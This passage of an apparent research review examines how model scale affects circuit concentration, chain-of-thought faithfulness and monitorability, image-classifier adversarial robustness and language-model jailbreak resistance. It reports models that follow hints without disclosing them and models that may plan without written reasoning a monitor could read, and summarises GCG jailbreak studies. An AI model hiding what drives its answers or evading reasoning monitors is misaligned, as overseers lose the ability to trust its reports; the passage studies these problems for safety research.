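| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The families differ sharply. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in one or two heads, which would make today's large models easier to study than people assume.

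Venkatesh accepts that the families differ in much more than attention. They had different training data, tokenizers and training recipes, and Qwen2.5 learned from about 60 times as much text. Venkatesh also worded the factual questions differently for each family. Any of these differences could affect how a model organises its computation.

The counts are also in different units. Each group of Qwen heads shares one set of values, and Venkatesh notes that switching off that set disrupts the whole group, so one ablation in Qwen2.5 is more like six or seven in Pythia. On repeated pairs, the six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could have disabled up to 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. The results for names fit this explanation, because the five highest-scoring heads in each Qwen model belong to a single group.

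A more serious problem is that the important heads in the two larger Qwen models are in the very first layer, for both names and facts. Everything later in the model builds on this layer, so damaging it could ruin almost any task, even if the model does the work specific to that task elsewhere.

Two details make general damage a more likely explanation. In both models, the same group of heads matters most for names and for facts, although the tasks have little in common. When Venkatesh switched off the top head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model also began to rank the wrong name above the right one. The wrong name appears twice in the sentence, so a damaged model that just repeats frequent words would make the same mistake.

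As a control, Venkatesh switched off a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that not every head is essential, but not that the first-layer heads are specific to names or facts. The test Gurnee and colleagues used for the French neuron would be more informative. They checked that switching it off harmed predictions on French text and barely affected predictions on other text. Venkatesh's interpretation would be much more convincing if Qwen2.5 could still write ordinary English without its top group of first-layer heads.

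Venkatesh also describes a sudden change between the two smallest Qwen models, after which factual recall depends on a single head. The text says the smallest model needed eight ablations on this task, but the paper's table of results gives one. If the table is right, the important head moved from the fifth layer to the first, but the circuit did not become more concentrated.

The Pythia rows are better evidence about size, since those models share a design and a training set. The number of ablations shows no consistent trend. Larger models needed slightly more for repeated pairs and fewer for the facts each model could recall. For shared facts, the number fell from 135 to 50 and then rose to 93. The 135 heads are 94% of the smallest model's total, so they hardly count as a circuit. As a share of all heads, the number for shared facts falls with size, from 94% to 13% to 9%.

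The choice of facts also changed the answer. Pythia-6.9B needed 4 ablations on the facts it knew and 93 on the easier facts that all three models knew. Because the choice of questions can make the same model look very concentrated or very spread out, comparing two sizes on a single set of questions doesn't tell us much. This may partly explain why earlier studies of Pythia circuits also disagreed about the effect of size. A fairer test would train models of several sizes on the same data, both with and without grouped-query attention. It would also count disabled heads the same way for each model and measure the damage to ordinary text.

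## Is written reasoning a worse guide to what larger models do?

Overall, written reasoning doesn't seem to become a worse guide to what models do as they grow. Larger models can do more tasks without it, so it may be less informative on easy tasks. But when a task is too long to do without written steps, larger models follow the steps they write very closely. They also seem at least as likely as smaller models to mention what influenced their answers.

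Researchers often call a chain of thought "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer, but they use the word for at least three properties:

- Dependence is whether the answer depends on the written steps.
- Disclosure is whether the steps mention what influenced the answer.
- Monitorability, as before, is how well an observer can predict or detect behaviour from the steps.

Suppose a user asks a chemistry question and adds that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model writes out a calculation and picks B. If it would have picked B without the calculation, the answer didn't depend on the written steps. If it picked B because of the professor's opinion and never mentioned this, the steps omit the real influence on the answer. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write a biased calculation, in which case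 the answer depends on the steps but they still omit the professor's influence.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the written reasoning of a model with 175 billion parameters to test whether its answers depended on that reasoning. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the steps they removed or changed.

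The results varied widely across eight multiple-choice tests. Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without reasoning, the model got 28% of the algebra problems and 96% of the easiest science questions right, so reasoning had little room to improve its science answers.

Lanham and colleagues tampered with the reasoning of only this model. To compare models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, they measured how often each gave the same answer with and without reasoning, which takes less computation. On seven of the eight tests, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the same answer more often than the 13-billion-parameter one, which suggests that it depended on its reasoning less. On six tests, the 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than any larger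 or smaller model. The researchers suspect that the smaller models weren't good enough to benefit from reasoning.

They also tried addition problems, where they could control the difficulty. Larger models depended less on their written reasoning, but every model depended on it more when there were more numbers to add.

### Does the measure just track accuracy?

A model that knows the right answer will usually give it both times, and this measure counts that as a lack of dependence. It does the same for a model that knows nothing but always picks option A. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tried to correct for the second problem. They shuffled the answer options, measured how often the model picked the same letter anyway, and divided the original score by this number. Three invented models show what the correction does when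 there are four options:

| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Knows almost every answer | 96% | About 25% | About 3.8 |

A higher score means less dependence. The knowledgeable model picks the same letter only when the right option lands in the same place by chance, one time in four.

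Bentham and colleagues tested three families of open models and found that accuracy explained only 2.5% of the variation (R²) in the original scores but 74% in the corrected ones. They argue that this makes the measure a poor test of faithfulness, since a more accurate model doesn't automatically give less honest reasons. The objection is good, but the 74% is less striking than it looks because, as the table shows, the correction itself gives higher scores to models that know the answers, which builds in some link with accuracy.

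The trend with size didn't disappear completely, since larger Llama 2 models still depended on their reasoning less than smaller ones, with or without the correction. But the larger models were also more accurate, so they may only have needed less help from the reasoning. Written reasoning can be honest even when a model could answer correctly without it.

### Swapping boxes

A better test would use a task that models can't do without writing, and for which researchers know what every step should be. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a puzzle with four boxes that contain the letters A, B, C and D. The model reads a list of swaps and writes down the contents of all four boxes after each one. Xin then replaces one of the model's steps with a wrong arrangement and lets the model continue. For example:

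| Step | Correct contents | After an edit to step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1. Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2. Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | C B D A (edited) |
| 3. Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | C B A D |
| 4. Swap boxes 1 and 4 | A C D B | D B A C |

A model that continues from the written text will answer D B A C, but one that has tracked the boxes internally could ignore the edit and answer A C D B.

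Xin ran 1,800 of these puzzles, with 2 to 24 swaps each, on 25 open-weight models (some were different training stages of the same model). In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the edited step 16% to 18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97% to 100% of the time at 14 billion. The rate also rose with size in the Gemma 3 family, from 27% to 98%, and in the Llama 3 family, from 7% to 73%.

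The models needed the written steps. When Xin asked for the answer alone, the models that were good at the puzzle averaged 4.1% on problems with four or more swaps. Guessing would be right about 4.2% of the time, because four letters have 24 possible arrangements.

Xin concludes that larger models depend on their reasoning more, mainly because they are more capable. Across all 25 models, the rate of following edits had a correlation of 0.99 with how often a model's own steps were right. A model that can't track the boxes can't follow an edit either, so Xin looked only at problems where the model's steps had been right up to the edit. Larger models still followed edits more often, but this restriction only partly removes the effect of capability, since the model still has to do the remaining swaps correctly.

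When the small models failed, they had probably lost track of the arrangement rather than ignored the written steps. The smallest Qwen3 models returned to the correct arrangement in only 3% to 4% of edited runs, about as often as they would have by guessing. Most of their other failures matched neither column of the table, as we would expect from a model that had lost track. The experiment is good evidence that models up to 14 billion parameters don't work around their written reasoning on this task, but weaker evidence that larger models depend on it more.

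The results also seem to conflict with an experiment by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, in which larger models recovered better from errors in mathematical reasoning. Xin explains that a wrong sum usually contradicts numbers still in the question, so a capable model can notice the error and redo the sum. In the box puzzle, the edited arrangement looks normal, and a model could detect the error only by redoing every swap from the start.

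### Needing the steps and using them

Xin thinks studies disagree because the results depend on how hard the task is for the model. A model that is too weak for a task can't make good use of written steps. A somewhat stronger model can do the task, but only by writing out steps. An even stronger model can do it without writing, so the steps may become redundant. This would explain why dependence on written steps peaked at 13 billion parameters on most of Lanham's tests and increased with harder addition problems.

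If this is right, no single model size is best for readable reasoning. As models improve, the tasks that require them to write out steps should get longer and harder, and their written reasoning on easier tasks may become less informative. Xin found an early sign of this on puzzles with only two swaps, where the smallest Qwen3 chat model solved 9% without writing any steps and the largest solved 58%. Xin expects models to eventually depend less on short chains of thought.

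Dependence on written reasoning doesn't seem to have fallen yet, though. The largest Qwen3 chat model followed the edit in all but about seven of its 1,800 edited runs (99.6%). Even if all seven exceptions were among the 300 two-swap puzzles, the model followed the edit on at least 97% of those. It could often solve these puzzles without written steps, but it used the steps when they were there. Lanham's measure would count the model as not depending on its reasoning in more than half of these puzzles, while Xin's shows almost complete dependence.

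This is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor models by reading their reasoning, but the puzzle is artificial, and Xin switched off Qwen3's longer "thinking" mode. Models much larger than 14 billion parameters may also be able to do far more than two swaps without writing out their reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that newer models do more work without writing it down. Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, so the model apparently couldn't use the extra computation the dots allowed. Some more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, do get better at maths problems when given meaningless filler before they answer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to measure the length of tasks that models can complete with no chain of thought. A model that can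 plan at length without writing could plan something dangerous without a monitor noticing. The length of tasks a model can complete this way is probably a more useful warning sign than its number of parameters.

### Do the steps mention what influenced the answer?

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models disclose when a hint influences their answers. Young asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first normally and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. For example, one hint gave the opinion of a Stanford professor, and another claimed to come from a stolen answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

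Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size appeared almost unrelated to this rate (R² = 0.07), and Young concludes that training and model family matter more.

However, this figure counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. In mixture-of-experts models, these can be a small fraction of the total. GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, so it counts as smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model. With total parameters, which Young lists for 11 of the 12 models, size explains about 55% of the variation in disclosure, and a model with ten times as many parameters discloses about 12 percentage points more often.

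It isn't obvious which way of counting is right, because active parameters better indicate how much computation a model can do before writing each token, while total parameters better indicate how much it can store. The models also come from nine families, so the link with total size could easily reflect differences in training. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that larger models are worse at disclosing what influenced them.

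How often models acknowledged a hint also depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Perhaps safety training teaches models to point out cheating but not to admit deference.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. A second method accepted certain key phrases and sent unclear cases to other judges, and it put disclosure of the professor's opinion at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Many models apparently mentioned the professor without making clear that the opinion had decided the answer. The rates also depend on which text the observer reads. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hints in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers to the user.

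Results are more favourable to larger models when models are asked to explain their answers. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) covers 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers changed the models' inputs and checked whether the explanations reflected what had affected the answers. Larger models did better within each family. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained an answer by editing the input in a way that should change the answer. The share of faithful explanations rose by 11.9 points with each doubling of model size. But larger models may just be better at working out which edit would change the answer, whether or not they can report how they reached the original one.

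### Can an observer predict what the model will do?

An incomplete explanation can still help an observer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether seeing a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answers to similar questions. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The benefit rose steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise in the Gemma 3 family, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. The researchers suggest that weak models explain themselves badly, and that size stops mattering once a model is moderately capable.

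However, *MonitorBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Wang, Sun and colleagues, found that more capable models tend to be less monitorable, according to Xin. It also found that monitorability is higher when the important information shapes the intermediate steps and not just the final answer, which fits Xin's account of task difficulty.

The most careful test of size comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which announced a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI used 13 evaluations to test whether another model could detect behavior such as cheating, bias or the use of a hint. Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and in almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and final answers. One exception was a test of whether a model was trying too hard to please the user, where monitorability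 was very low. Similarly, models in Young's study often did not mention that they had deferred to a professor.

To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models of increasing depth and width, the largest using roughly 100 times as much training compute as the smallest. It gave them all the same further training on maths, science and coding, then varied how long each one reasoned. Longer reasoning made models more capable and easier to monitor, so a small model with long reasoning could often match a large model with short reasoning. Longer reasoning may also help models resist some attacks.

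When two models were equally capable in this way, the smaller one was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI had expected this, because a larger model does more computation inside its layers for each token it writes. A developer could therefore replace a large model on a low reasoning setting with a smaller model that reasons for longer. This would use more computation and might sacrifice a little capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The evidence is limited, since OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

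This is probably the best evidence that size makes written reasoning less useful, but it applies to models of equal capability. It doesn't show that a large model becomes hard to monitor when it reasons at length about a difficult problem. The evidence may also explain some of the disagreement about capability, because a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer, which gives an observer more to read, or by growing, in which case it may need to write less.

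In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This could teach a model to reason in ways that people can't follow. OpenAI tracked two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, although much longer runs might still reduce it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that in two small models, capability and monitorability sometimes rose together during this kind of training and sometimes moved in opposite directions. In Qwen3-4B, the link was negative for maths but positive for code. Developers may also be able to train models for monitorability directly, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes.

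A change in design could also reduce monitorability without adding any parameters. Looped language models run the same layers several times before writing each token, so they do more computation between tokens. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in the Ouro family of models. With more loops, monitorability fell on three of eight tasks, all three of which involved questions with planted cues, and stayed roughly level on the other five. Weaker reasoning can't explain the drop, because the models hadn't become worse at reasoning.

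## Does more compute make image classifiers robust?

More compute makes image classifiers more robust, but mainly when developers use it for adversarial training, and the gains shrink quickly. Image classification is the clearest test of whether compute improves robustness, because the rules define exactly what the attacker may change and what the right answer is.

The best-studied test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and each number ranges from 0 to 255. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change each number by at most 8, a limit written as 8/255.

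Researchers usually run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on the 10,000 test images. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. The top classifier on the public leaderboard RobustBench has an accuracy of 93.68% before the attack and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. AutoAttack therefore succeeds on about 21% of the images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

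Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that these scores are upper limits, because a stronger attack might fool the classifier on more images. One classifier on the leaderboard scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack cut its score to 73.10%.

### Size without adversarial training

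An ordinary network on the leaderboard gets 94.78% of normal images right and 0% of attacked ones. Ordinary training rewards a network of any size for using any pattern that predicts the label, including non-robust features, which a tiny change to the image can reverse.

To measure how bad the problem is, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with over 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If the network's "cats" fill nearly all of the space of possible images, every picture of a dog has one close by. For CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, the estimate was about 2,650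 on images of the same size, so a lot more data hadn't fixed the problem.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It reports tests of 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Attack success fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data. But the attacks covered images with geometric patterns, added noise or swapped photographs for artistic versions, and did not use the model's parameters to find its weak points. The results are probably better evidence about coping with odd pictures than about resisting an adversary who can inspect the model. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two trends overlap.

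### Size with adversarial training

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44% in 2018. Since then, work that Howe and colleagues summarise has found that deeper networks, wider networks and extra data all help. The leaderboard shows roughly how much, because some teams trained two sizes of the same kind of network, called a WideResNet:

| Year and extra training images | 36 million parameters | 267 million parameters |
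|---|---|---|
| 2020, none | Not listed | 57.1% |
| 2020, extra images | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| 2021, 100 million generated images | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| 2023, better generated images | 67.3% (20 million images) | 70.7% (50 million images) |

Larger networks have been more robust, but extra data has helped more. Having about seven times as many parameters added roughly 3 points, while training the same large network on extra images added almost 9. The small network from 2023 also beat the large one from 2021.

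### A scaling law for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from the size of the model and the amount of training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built one for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images each. Before training on an image, they altered it in ten steps to make the network misclassify it, so training took about nine times as much compute as usual.

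CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the rest came from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues deliberately used generators of different quality and measured each one's FID, a score for how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. Zero is perfect, and theirs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. For a network with N parameters that learns from D perfect generated images, their formula is

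error ≈ 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where the error combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grows. The third stays the same however large both become, and worse images make it larger. With the best generator they had, it is about 0.56. The formula also predicted results well for two generators that they had left out when fitting it.

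Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too big for its training budget. Using about the same compute, they trained a network with only 79 million parameters on more images, and it scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for the larger network. They then used much more compute to train a network with 366 million parameters, which scored 73.71% and still leads the leaderboard.

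### What a ceiling below 100% means

Bartoldson and colleagues also found that accuracy under attack is roughly 1.26 − 0.75 × error. Combining the two formulas gives the predictions below, assuming that a developer splits the compute between parameters and images in the best way. (They apply to an attack slightly weaker than AutoAttack, which would give scores about a point lower.)

| Training compute (operations) | Best available generator | Perfect generated images |
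|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Each tenfold increase in compute closes only about a quarter of the remaining gap to the ceiling, which comes from the third term of the formula. If the ceiling is really 90%, even an infinitely large network trained this way on unlimited perfect data would fail on one attacked image in ten.

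Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people on this test would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited images as good as real ones. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the best AI chips available at the time, and several hundred million times the compute used for their own best model.

This figure is very uncertain because it extends the curve almost a billionfold beyond the data. Near a ceiling, a tiny change in the formula makes an enormous difference to the compute required. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula that also matched their results, with a constant term of 0.52 instead of 0.48. Under that formula, the ceiling is about 87%, and no amount of compute would reach 90%. Both estimates apply to one training method and one family of networks, and a better method could have a higher ceiling.

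### Why people score about 90%

A ceiling could also mean that something is wrong with the test. To check, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model, and got about 64% right on average. If people got all of the other 7,371 images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

Some of the attacked images no longer fitted their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if one person confidently gave the right label, or if at least two of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) gave it. They found 727 invalid images. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had created what looked like a different animal or object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model. A model that calls such a picture a dog is arguably right, even if the benchmark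 label is "horse". Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about 6 points, to 79.49% for the model and 96.46% for people, so these images explain much of the human error but none of the 17-point gap between people and the model.

The human score is a rough estimate because it comes from three people who already knew the dataset and relies on an unchecked assumption about the other 7,371 images. The participants also got more than a tenth of the 2,629 images wrong before any attack, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. And 90% doesn't measure how robust human vision is, because the attacks targeted the model, not the people.

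The close match with the ceiling may be partly a coincidence too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on more robust networks produce images that fool people more often. If so, more robust classifiers would lead to more invalid images and a lower human score.

### Does compute alone do anything?

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, were even more pessimistic. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, varying the model size, training method, number of attack steps and whether the model also learned from a million generated images. Among the best models at each level of compute, robust accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute raises robust accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%, and getting from 60% to 70% takes about 5 million times the compute.

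Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with far less compute. By their own rule for estimating training compute, their best run used only about 34 times as much as the most expensive setup that Debenedetti and colleagues tried. The main difference was probably data, since Bartoldson and colleagues had 300 million distinct generated images instead of one million. Debenedetti and colleagues had seen signs of this, because accuracy rose faster with compute in their models that used generated images.

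Their curve therefore describes what happens when a developer adds compute but hardly any new data. They also couldn't reproduce an earlier result of 63.58%, getting 59.92% with what should have been the same setup. Unknown details made a difference of almost 4 points, which is more than the gain from a sevenfold increase in parameters in the leaderboard comparisons. The two teams disagree about how steep the curve is, but both conclude that compute alone won't solve the problem.

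### Where the benchmark stands now

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. When Bunzel (2026) surveyed the leaderboard for *VanillaBench*, all 98 models in this category dated from 2018 to 2024. The leaderboard doesn't include a slightly better model, a vision transformer that reached 74.97% in 2025, which Wu, Song and colleagues describe in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They started from a smaller transformer that scored 71.31%. Switching to one with roughly three times the parameters added 0.9 points. Training the smaller one for three times as long took about the same compute and added 1.2 points. They reached 74.97% by doing both and training for even longer.

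Bunzel compared robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were less accurate on normal images, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong classifiers whose robust accuracy rises from 42.2% for a network with 44.5 million parameters to 62.3% for one with 196.5 million. Size may not explain the whole increase, because the smallest network also had a shorter and simpler training schedule.

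Reznik and colleagues then generated images that made pairs of these classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, but the average for each pair had to be 50% because its two classifiers always gave opposite answers. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in creating the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A classifier can therefore resist small pixel changes and still label unusual pictures differently from people.

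### Models that read images and text

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are much larger than the CIFAR-10 classifiers, but the same attacks work on them. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of one such model, LLaVA-1.5. Under attack, the ordinary version averaged 1.0 across four tests of describing images and answering questions about them. A version whose image-reading component had some adversarial training averaged 20.1. The third version, from *Double Visual Defense* (2025), had adversarial training both when it learned to match images with captions and when it learned to follow instructions, and averaged 61.5.

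Letting a model reason for longer also uses more compute, but on its own it does little against image attacks, because extra reasoning can't do much if the attack has already corrupted the model's perception of the image. McDonald and colleagues report that attacked images fooled OpenAI's o1-v 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the longest reasoning setting tested. They found that longer reasoning also did little for InternVL 3.5, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, until they gave its image-reading component some adversarial training. After that, longer reasoning made the model significantly more robust. In one example, the original model checked for a weevil's long snout, failed to detect it and gave the wrong answer, while the retrained model detected the snout and could use it in its reasoning.

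## Are larger language models harder to attack?

Larger language models are often harder to attack, most reliably when they have had safety training. But they often resist prompt injection no better than smaller models, and sometimes they do worse. How well a model resists attack also depends on how capable the attacker is and how long the model reasons before it answers.

### Classifiers without safety training

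Howe and colleagues ran the most careful test of how size affects a model's vulnerability to attack. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models into classifiers by replacing the final layer and training each model on 20,000 examples of a task. Without its original final layer, the smallest Pythia model has 7.6 million parameters instead of 14 million. Attacks on classifiers are easy to score because they either change the label or don't. The main attack, GCG, added ten tokens to the end of each text.

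The results for Pythia varied widely across the six tasks. When the models judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, attacks worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, where the models judged whether one word was longer than another, model size made no visible difference.

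Capability can't explain this pattern. The largest Pythia model was more accurate than the smallest on WordLength before the attack (at least 96.0%, compared with 87.6%), but it was no more robust.

Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed harder to attack when classifying film reviews and judging which chatbot conversation was less harmful, but not when detecting spam. Robustness also varied less with size than it did for Pythia, partly because the Qwen2.5 models covered a 28-fold range of sizes, while the Pythia models covered a 1,500-fold range. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous training dataset also contributed.

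Howe and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5 chat models that had been through safety training, using harmful questions from a test called StrongREJECT. This time, every increase in size made the models more robust. Before any attack, the smallest model refused only 55.6% of the questions, while the largest refused 98.1%. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because they counted only the questions that each model had refused at first. But this meant they tested the smallest model on the questions it was best at refusing, which, if anything, probably made it look more robust than it was.

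### Learning a defence from fewer examples

Howe and colleagues think the chat models improved with size because larger models learn more from each example in safety training. They tested this by adversarially training their classifiers. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but they used more compute.

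Each round of training takes more compute for a larger model, so one with ten times the parameters would have to finish in about a tenth of the rounds to use the same total. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 rounds and one with 10 billion needs 8. The larger model learns from 60% fewer examples but uses four times the compute. That is worthwhile if people have to write the attacks by hand, but not if a computer can generate them with little compute.

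Larger models may not learn faster from adversarial training, though. Howe and colleagues found that it reduced attack success rates by the same proportion in large and small models, so larger models kept any initial advantage but didn't increase it. If each round halves the attack success rate, a model that starts at 40% reaches 5% in three rounds, while one that starts at 80% needs four. So larger models probably need fewer examples partly because they start out more robust.

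Larger models did have an advantage when the attack changed. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on spam with the attacker's tokens at the end of the text, then moved the tokens to a point 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens went at the start of the text, no model of any size resisted reliably, though they ran this test only once per model because it took a lot of compute. Larger models apparently learned a more general defense than ignoring the last few words, but it didn't cover the whole text.

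Larger size didn't always help when models faced a different attack from the one they had trained against. Training against GCG made models of all sizes more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack, but larger models didn't benefit more. Training against random tokens reduced GCG's success rate against small models from over 95% to under 75%, but did little for larger models. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple methods are enough to help a model that fails almost every time, and that the larger models were already failing less often than that.

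### Can defenders outspend attackers?

Whether defence is winning also depends on how much compute each side uses. Howe and colleagues compared the two for Pythia models on spam detection. They saved a copy of each model after every round of adversarial training, then measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time against each copy. They plotted the defender's compute on the horizontal axis and the attacker's on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales.

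On such a plot, the slope of a model's line shows how much more compute the attacker needs when the defender adds compute. If the slope is s, the attacker needs 2^s times as much compute each time the defender's compute doubles. That means twice as much at a slope of 1, but only about 41% more at a slope of 0.5. The slope was below 1 for every model size tested, which favours the attacker.

However, the lines for larger models were higher and further to the left, so attackers needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. The invented example below shows how these two findings can both be true. In it, every model has a slope of 0.5, so the compute needed for an attack doubles each time defence compute quadruples.

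| Compute spent on defence | Attack on small model | Attack on medium model | Attack on large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| 400 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |

At the lowest level of defence, attacking the large model takes 2.5 times as much compute as defending it. By the bottom row, the attack again takes less compute than the defence. A developer who kept training the same model would eventually need more compute than the attacker, but one who also kept making the model larger might not. Howe and colleagues think that if the trend continues, large enough models with adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

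That condition is far from certain. The plot covers one task and one family of models with at most 12 billion parameters, far fewer than today's largest models have. It also covers only attacks that use the method the defender trained against, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attacker used a new method.

The attacker's compute is also measured for a single text, whereas a developer does adversarial training only once. In one comparison on spam, adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute cut an attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. Each attack used a millionth of the original training compute, so ten attacks used as much compute as the whole defence. The plot is a good reason to expect adversarial training to remain useful as models grow, but we can't tell from it at what size defenders would win, or whether they would win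 against a person who writes jailbreaks by hand.

### The same safety training at three sizes

Released chatbots of different sizes usually differ in their safety training too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gave the same safety training to models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, then sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and measured how often it didn't refuse. The average fell from 78% at 150 million parameters to 70% at 300 million and 49% at 1 billion.

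A drop of 29 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The models came from an earlier project, DataDecide, which trained several models on each dataset, changing only the random choices made during training. At 1 billion parameters, a single model's average typically differed by about 3.4 points from the average across models trained on the same dataset. But the smaller models were also trained on less text, so the drop may not be due to the number of parameters alone.

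The percentages are probably too high. The AI judge missed many refusals, and checking against human labels lowered its estimate for 1-billion-parameter models trained on 25 datasets from 52.8% to 27.8%. If the judge missed refusals more often in the smaller models' answers, the true effect of size would be smaller than it looks.

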